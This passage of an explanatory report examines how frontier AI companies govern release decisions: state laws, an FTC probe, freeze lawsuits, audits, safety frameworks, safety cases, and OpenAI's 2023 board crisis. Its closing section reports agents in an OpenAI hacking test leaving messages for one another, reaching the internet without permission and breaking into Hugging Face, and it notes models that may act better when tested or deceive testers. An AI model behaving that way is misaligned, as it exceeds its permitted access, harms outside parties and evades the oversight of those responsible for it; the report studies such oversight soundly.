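| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers report to the public and the state | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers report to the public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
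| Illinois, SB 315 | As above, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models report to the Commission, which can evaluate the models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Yes, but only within the EU |
| White House accord | Companies report to their own board committees and hire outside auditors | None | No |

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

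The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. About two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, and the agency plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The agency had announced no charges by mid-November.

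Such an investigation can uncover what a company's directors knew, which the state laws mostly let companies keep private. But the FTC mainly has the power to sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it is hard to accuse a company of deception if it describes its dangers honestly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they direct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. He also belongs to a White House task force that, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, is aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulating it.

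### Asking a court for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order forbidding each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also prohibit work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

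The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies violate the state's policy that frontier AI be developed safely, create a public nuisance and endanger other people's computer systems. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable. Warnings that protect a company against claims by its investors may therefore help other people sue it.

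To bring the case, the groups must show that the companies' conduct caused them a loss. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with AI's dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well meet this requirement.

Winning a freeze will be much harder. California's legislature requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents but still lets them release new models, so a judge may hesitate to impose a ban that the legislature did not. The judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that writes better software than its predecessor but knows less biology. The suit was still pending when Anthropic's shares began trading a week later.

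In September, Florida made a more modest request, asking the judge in its existing lawsuit against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was also pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want the court to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models follow human values.

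OpenAI responded to Florida by saying that governments should set safety standards for the whole industry, "not just one company." In the Hawaii case, it had argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. This argument has some merit, because a judge hears only the parties before her and cannot set up an agency to inspect the next model. But if courts accept it, the plaintiffs will have to go back to the politicians whose inaction led them to sue.

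## Procedures proposed for making the decision well

A founder, a trustee, a regulator and a judge might each be able to stop a release, but they would probably all learn about the model from the same few documents. If those documents leave out actions the model took in tests without being asked, it hardly matters who makes the final decision. Some governance researchers therefore pay more attention to how a company prepares and checks a decision than to who makes it. They borrow most of their proposals from banking and other industries that have managed serious risks for longer.

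Many specialists support these proposals. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). About half of the 51 who replied worked at AI companies. Risk assessments before release scored 1.9 on average and outside audits of models 1.8. Changes to a company's own organization scored a little lower. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each scored 1.4, and an internal audit team scored 1.3. Judging by public information, the leading AI companies had none of these three at the time. The practices were easy to agree with because the survey described them in general terms and didn't ask how much delay or expense each one would be worth.

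### Risk committees, risk officers and auditors

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who spend more time on the company's risks than the full board can. In the example of the model with mixed test results, the committee could question the safety team before the board discusses the release. But its members work part-time and get most of their information from executives. The test report might reach them the night before the launch, with the model's unrequested actions described in an appendix.

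A chief risk officer is the senior executive in charge of managing risk. She gathers information from across the company and reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so the directors can question someone who isn't responsible for selling the model. She may still hesitate to contradict a chief executive who sets her pay, but she is more independent if only the board can dismiss her.

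An internal audit team examines how well the company manages risk and reports its findings to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. If the risk officer reports that the model refused nearly every request for help with a biological weapon, the auditor might add that the testers spent only two days trying to get around the refusals.

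Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests could mislead its board. Researchers may never test for some dangerous capability, or their tests may not predict much about how the model behaves in real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. A future model might also deceive its testers. Auditors could question the choice of tests and sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret the results. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework when that would mean a costly pause.

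Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Senior managers can win auditors over informally, even if the auditors are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

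*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of the company's governance, including who can approve a release or override a refusal. Model audits reveal the most about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, and they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits stay useful for longer because governance changes more slowly.

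The paper puts the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases or so. A company might therefore audit its governance every year and quickly check the tests before each release. Auditors also need access to secrets that a company wants few people to see. One solution is for employees to audit the most sensitive material and outside specialists to audit the rest, under an internal head of audit.

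### Three lines of defense

The three-lines model divides risk management among three groups so that someone is responsible for every danger. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies. Research and product managers take the risks, so they are the first line and must manage those risks. The risk, legal and compliance teams are the second line, which helps the managers and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of the other two.

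In the example, the research lead would have to explain the unrequested actions. The risk team would ask whether the explanation is sound and whether more tests are needed, and the auditors would check whether the risk team had really challenged the research lead. Without such a scheme, the safety researchers and the lawyers might each assume that the other group was dealing with the problem.

Banks widely adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which had exposed serious failures of risk management. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their employer used it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited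 units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But this measures perceived risk, and the managers may have wanted to believe the audit was worthwhile.

The model has also failed to prevent scandals at companies that used it. Critics say risk teams have been too close to the staff who bring in revenue, or have known too little to challenge them. They also warn that when several groups share responsibility, each may rely on the others.

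Like a company and its regulator, the three lines can also fail together if they all rely on the same summary. Suppose the managers' report leaves out one in five serious flaws, and the risk team and the auditors read only that report. Both will miss those flaws, and so would a fourth group reading the same report. The auditors therefore need to see the original test results.

### Ethics boards

An ethics board is a committee, often with outside members, that considers whether a company's plans are morally right. Most ethics boards can only advise, so their main way to put pressure on a company is publicity. Google announced an outside council on AI in 2019 and closed it about a week later after protests over its choice of members. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools.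 Their resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board with only two members.

A company could also sign a contract that gives an ethics board binding power over releases. Meta's Oversight Board already has such power over individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, though not over AI models. An ethics board with this power would closely resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and have the same weakness, because its members would depend on the company for their information. The company would probably also choose the first members, and it has little reason to pick people who are likely to refuse a release.

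### Staff who disagree with the summary

Some of the researchers who ran the tests may think management's summary is too optimistic. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. He suggests that the engineer should be able to go to internal audit, which does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal dangerous technical details to outsiders.

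California's SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company. Directors must receive these reports at least once a quarter. A quarterly report could come too late if a launch is two weeks away, so a company would also need a faster route for urgent warnings. Anonymity is hard to guarantee when only five people have seen a result. A reporting channel also cannot help if no employee notices the danger.

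### Outside evaluators inside the company

Companies already hire outside groups to test particular models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR looks for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for deception, and Irregular for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. But outside checks mostly don't cover how a company uses a powerful model internally before release. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

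An embedded evaluator in the example might have seen the first unrequested action and heard what the researchers said about it at the time, which is much better than reading a summary two weeks before launch. But the value of embedding evaluators depends on whether they may tell the board, a regulator or the public what they saw, and on who can remove them. If the company can remove them at any time, they may soften a report to keep their access.

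The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar arrangement since the late 1970s, stationing its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The inspectors work for the government, and the commission can order a plant to shut down. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither the operator nor the resident inspectors had recognized in time. An AI evaluator working at a company by invitation would have less power than those inspectors and would be looking for problems that are harder to see.

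### How safety frameworks divide the decision

A company with a safety framework tries to settle some of the argument before the results come in, for example by setting conditions for halting development or release, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. Such procedures can change what a company does. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, describe how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, reviewing the social effects of each version before deciding whether to release a more capable one. They also warn that published principles can make a company appear to serve the public when it does not.

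If the model with mixed test results belonged to OpenAI, the decision would fall under the company's Preparedness Framework. In the original 2023 version, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a Preparedness team runs the tests and writes the reports. Under the current version, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, this group reports to OpenAI's leadership and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The leadership decides whether to release the model, and the committee can stop the release.

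The framework works best when the danger is a capability. It covers biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, so the group could compare the software-writing model's hacking skills with a written threshold. But the unrequested actions concern what the model tends to do, and there may be no threshold for how many are too many. thezvi also points out that no team of testers can find everything that users eventually will, so a threshold needs a margin for abilities the tests missed.

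Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the company could release it. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is built around roadmaps for the company's safety work and risk reports on its models, and it drops an earlier pledge to pause.

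At Anthropic, a risk report would be the natural place to explain the unrequested actions in the example. Although the board's safety and risk committee could question the report's conclusions and the trustees could ask to see the evidence behind them, the report would still be management's account of the risk.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

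Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the company's new *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of its older *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI will stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of capability, the highest threshold. It also provides for outside evaluations and gives the Safety Advisory Group a role in judging thresholds. The coalition finds none of these commitments in the new framework, which says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The new framework also covers fewer models. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally, where the danger is that a model escapes oversight.

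The difference matters because OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. One could defend the narrower document by arguing that companies should not be fined over promises that go beyond the law, because they would then stop making them. But this means the public can rely least on the most ambitious commitments.

OpenAI had said it would review its older framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025. The framework also left the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update, so OpenAI had to choose them after deciding that Astra, its new flagship model, had critical capabilities in cyberattacks. The company said on 18 August that it would update the framework and was slowing its training in the meantime.

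A framework is meant to set the standard before the company has spent heavily on a model and wants to use it. Detailed safeguards for Astra would have been hard to write in 2025, when nobody knew exactly what it would be able to do, but OpenAI could at least have decided in advance who would have to approve the new safeguards, and that training would stop until they had done so.

### Safety cases

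A safety case requires a company to argue that its system is safe, whereas most safety tests look for signs of danger, and finding none is easily mistaken for proof of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest claim. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required the company, for some advanced models, to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

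Suppose engineers retrain the model in the example, and it then completes 300 test tasks without an unrequested action. A model that takes an unrequested action in 1% of tasks would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The tests therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it could take almost 10,000 unrequested actions daily.

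To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests. It would have to state in its safety case what rate is acceptable and why. If it could not run that many tests, it would have to show that something else, such as software that blocks harmful actions, made up for the uncertainty.

A company can make a safety case before training a model as well as before releasing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A case for continuing training cannot rely on finished tests, so much of it would concern containment. For example, before the July attack on Hugging Face, a safety case for OpenAI's security test would probably have claimed that the agents could not communicate with one another, but about 1,200 of them did. A reviewer who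 asked for evidence of that claim might have found the weakness before the agents did.

A safety case can fail when the people writing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. An AI company that has announced a launch date could easily write its safety case to support a conclusion it has already reached, so someone with no stake in the launch should review it.

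### What is different about AI

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can use decades of accident records to estimate how often a part will fail. AI companies have no such record for the disasters that worry people most, so they rely partly on forecasts. Their products also change much faster. A reactor may run for 40 years with the same basic design, while an AI company may replace its best model several times before auditors agree on how to examine the first one.

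Unlike a valve or a wing, a model might also recognize a test and behave better during it, so good test results may show only how the model behaves when it is being evaluated. Monitoring a model in ordinary work, including inside the company, is therefore more useful than adding more tests of the usual kind.

The lesson from nuclear power and aviation that carries over best to AI is to separate the people who check a decision from the people who profit from it, because this does not depend on accident statistics or a stable design. But those industries have strong regulators who can insist on the separation. At most AI companies, the executives who would have to accept the checks also decide how independent the checkers are.

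### What the companies have adopted

AI companies have more of these arrangements than they did in 2023. OpenAI has its SSC and its Safety Advisory Group, and its agreements with California and Delaware require its for-profit company to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the company has set up a research team to demonstrate how its methods for controlling models could fail. The team's role is close to what Schuett wants from auditors, but its job is to challenge technical methods rather than the whole company's risk management.

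Google sends plans for dealing with a model that reaches an alert threshold to internal councils, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Council members know the technology well, but they are employees, and Google's management can change or abolish the councils. Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's dangers to society.

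The EU's code of practice may push companies further. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Of the five companies, only Meta has not accepted this duty, though it did join the White House accord. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was independently checking AI companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

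## Whether a board will overrule a chief executive when it is costly

Good procedures can give directors the right evidence, but the directors still have to act on it, sometimes against a chief executive whom the staff and investors support. A board meant to guard a company's mission offers no protection if it would never do this. The best-known test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back five days later.

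### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then controlled the whole organization and answered to no stockholders. On Friday 17 November, four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. OpenAI announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as the company's president. He resigned within hours, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

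SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote that day that three senior researchers were reportedly leaving too. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that evaluated risks from AI, so the dispute did not simply divide safety staff from product staff.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that his company finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar. The subsidiary could have hired Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft soon announced that it had hired the two men, and it promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

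Many of those employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, at a price that eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect about $2.8 million if the sale went ahead, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

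The board reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, signed a letter supporting his return and then voted to reinstate him. Sutskever feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Most of the four left the board. GeekWire reports that messages disclosed at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit show Altman and Microsoft executives discussing candidates for the board in the days after his dismissal. Altman therefore had a say in choosing the people who would oversee him.

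### How far safety was the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

In that summary, OpenAI said the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale accepted that the board had described its reasons accurately and had expected the dismissal to ease management problems rather than destabilize the company. But the directors had given stakeholders no warning and Altman no chance to respond, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments,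 Probe Conclusion* (2024).

The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). These findings are consistent, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

Musk lost his lawsuit, but testimony at the trial complicates the published summary. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his report to the other directors, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." The directors based their vote partly on that report.

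Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Tasha McCauley, who also voted for the dismissal, said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This worried her because she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher.

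Safety was a large part of why these directors cared about oversight, but they were not trying to stop a particular dangerous model. Even the testimony about particular products was mostly about what the board or others had been told. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this, and the expert did not testify to whether it was true.

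Altman denied the central accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of misunderstandings. Several witnesses against him had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But Sutskever also owns about $7 billion of OpenAI, according to CTech. That stake makes his criticism of Altman more credible, since he could lose money by damaging the company. It may also have been a second reason he changed his mind in 2023.

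### Profit without stockholders

The 2023 board did not answer to stockholders, yet people with money at stake still defeated it. Within weeks of that defeat, Roberto Tallarita took the idea of amoral drift, which Hart and Zingales had developed for companies with many small stockholders, and applied it to AI companies.

In their account, a company can lose its social purpose even if most of its stockholders value it. Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company whose shares trade at $100, and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A stockholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to save the river if the choice were hers alone. But if her shares have a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth 50 cents to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this may pollute the river themselves to keep the share price high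 and bidders away. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from ordinary stockholders, for example by giving some shares extra votes or by putting a charitable foundation in charge. OpenAI had gone about as far this way as a company can. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. The company had given large financial stakes to employees and to Microsoft, whose work and computers it could not do without. These "superstakeholders," as the chapter calls them, can cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary stockholder cannot do by selling her shares to someone else.

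Paying employees in shares also changes which risks they want the company to take. Someone who earns only a salary has reason to prefer caution, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. If she owns shares, success could make her rich. An AI researcher also has less to fear from failure than most employees because she can easily find another job.

### Whether that explains Altman's return

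Much of what happened in 2023 fits this account. The staff had a valuable share sale to protect, and Microsoft could offer them jobs and the computers they needed to continue their work. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

But the employees might have rebelled even if they had owned no shares. The board had suddenly removed their chief executive without telling them what he had done. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Murati thought Altman had sown distrust among executives and had sometimes deceived her, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology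 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

If money was the main reason for the revolt, a better explanation from the board would not have prevented it. If confusion and loyalty were the main reasons, the board might have succeeded by telling the staff and Microsoft at once what Altman had done. The events don't show which explanation is right, because the board never gave the staff or Microsoft a full account. The chapter describes its own account of what happened as speculation.

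Even directors who cared only about safety might have taken Altman back once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, so the reversal does not prove that the directors came to care more about profit than safety. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% under a chief executive the board does not trust. Dismissing him lowers it to 4% if the staff stay, but raises it to 6% if they leave and build the same systems at a company where no body is charged with protecting the mission. The dismissal then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a walkout is below one half.

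Better directors would have faced the same threat, because the board had legal power over OpenAI but not over the people who worked there. That makes the episode more worrying for supporters of mission guardians. Fried and Reiter's warning that a guardian can hurt investors and still fail to protect the mission applies here too.

### Drift since 2023

Drift is gradual, so the years after the dismissal are a better test of the theory than the five days. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Later that year it dissolved the team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that team, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft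 rights to OpenAI's technology even after AGI.

The most important change in the other direction gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the power to halt a release. Two state attorneys general had insisted on this, which supports the chapter's conclusion that the public should not leave the problem to companies' own arrangements.

The SSC may also be better placed than the 2023 board because it can stop a single model without dismissing anyone. If a three-month delay cost stockholders $4 billion, or 0.32% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, an employee with $5 million of shares would lose about $16,000. Few employees would quit over that. Never releasing a model that took two years to build could cost far more, and employees might then threaten to leave again. The committee is therefore most likely to prevail when a short delay is enough to make the model safe.

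Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic that ordinarily carry no votes, but they also supply much of its computing power. By the chapter's reasoning, their influence comes mainly from this supply, so denying them votes changes little. Having several suppliers should help Anthropic more, because no single one can stop its work as Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's. Employees might still follow a dismissed chief executive to another company. Now that Anthropic is listed, they can eventually sell their shares on the open market instead of depending on a single private sale, but they will also see within minutes how investors react to a board decision.

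The chapter discusses giving employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But such shares usually pay out after three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Somebody also has to set the goals, and one study the chapter cites found that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental goals in their pay plans. Another option is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, raised through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises. Breaking the promises would cost stockholders money. But few investors would want such bonds, and a frontier AI company needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

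### Delays that the SSC requested

Testimony from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, is direct evidence that the committee uses its power. He testified in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, a group generally critical of OpenAI, quotes the transcript and calls this encouraging.

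The testimony is better evidence than a company's description of its own governance, because Kolter gave it under oath and could have faced questions about it. It shows that the committee does not approve whatever it receives. In the example of the model with mixed test results, a request for more data could give the testers the time they need without anyone having to accuse the chief executive of recklessness.

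Kolter said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, so his account does not show that it has overruled a determined chief executive. The executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. A formal request could be for a two-day delay to check a test result or a three-month delay that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI has not said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted to know. The company's training pauses in 2026 would be evidence that directors will overrule executives only if directors had imposed them on reluctant executives.

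### Mythos and DeepMind

The evidence about Anthropic's trustees is weaker. According to a press report based on an unnamed source, they encouraged a limited release of Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. The trustees have no authority over releases, so they could only have given advice. If the report is right, they discuss particular models with the company, which is more than their formal powers require. But Anthropic's executives may already have wanted to limit the release, in which case the trustees didn't overrule anyone. The source may also have wanted to make the trust look effective. The trustees could resolve much of this uncertainty by publicly describing their advice.

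DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for independence from Google, which had bought the London laboratory in 2014. They wanted a separate legal structure, possibly a form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing, The Wall Street Journal reported that May.

DeepMind never had a guardian with legal power over Google, so this was not a case of a guardian failing to act. But it shows how hard it is to create one after a company has been sold. Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its computers and staff, so it had little reason to give up control. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their guardians before they needed most of their money, when investors could still decline to invest.

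DeepMind also fits the theory of superstakeholders poorly. Its founders used their position to seek more protection for its mission, while OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back a chief executive dismissed by the board responsible for protecting the mission. People whom a company cannot easily replace can strengthen or weaken the protection of its mission, depending on what they want and whether they have somewhere else to go.

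### The record that would settle the question

A body with veto power may have great influence without ever using it. Suppose two companies each release ten models in a year, and their safety committees approve all ten. At one company, executives had already abandoned two other models because they knew the committee would refuse them, while the other company's committee approves anything. An outsider could not tell the two committees apart by counting vetoes.

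Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has used its powers. A useful record would also include, for each model, management's recommendation, written before the committee gave its view, and the committee's decision and reasons. The record should cover approvals as well as refusals, because a list of vetoes would not show what the committee let through.

Executives might still write a cautious recommendation because they expect the committee to insist on one. To detect this, the company could record a planned release date when training ends and note every later change, who asked for it and roughly what it cost. If the committee's questions repeatedly delayed releases by months, outsiders could see its influence even if it never voted against a release.

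OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing all this immediately, since an explanation of why a model is unsafe might help someone misuse it. It could give the full record to the attorneys general right away and publish a version some months later, after fixing the weakness. Executives might also put less in writing, or directors might refuse a release mainly to look independent. The published reasons would help readers judge whether directors had done so, because a committee that wanted real changes should be able to name the test result that worried it and say what the company did about it.

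## Whether directors learn of dangers in time

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release, but only if its members know there is a reason to. They are part-time directors and do not watch the tests. In September 2024 Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases." Executives therefore decide most of what the committee hears, and they plan the briefings around releases.

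A warning also has to pass through several people before it reaches a director. Suppose it goes through a test team, an on-call engineer, a security manager and an executive, and each passes on 80% of genuine warnings. The directors then hear about only 41% of them, even if nobody deliberately hides anything. A second, independent route that is equally reliable, such as internal audit, would raise the figure to 65%. Sending directors every warning would not solve the problem, because they would miss the important warnings among thousands of trivial ones.

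### How an earlier board learned of ChatGPT

In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis's later testimony supports her account.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of Toner's successors on the board, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

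Taylor and Summers had a fair point about the danger, since adding a chat window to a model that customers can already use creates less risk than releasing a new model. But their reply explains why management may not have thought the launch worth reporting, and doesn't show that the board knew about it. ChatGPT became the most important product in OpenAI's history. Executives who report only what they expect to matter will leave out whatever they have underestimated, including dangers.

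### What staff noticed in May and June 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the problem back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others soon did the same, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

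Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The team could have alerted the security staff or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not identify the team in its report or say whom the team told.

The security staff received a separate warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required."

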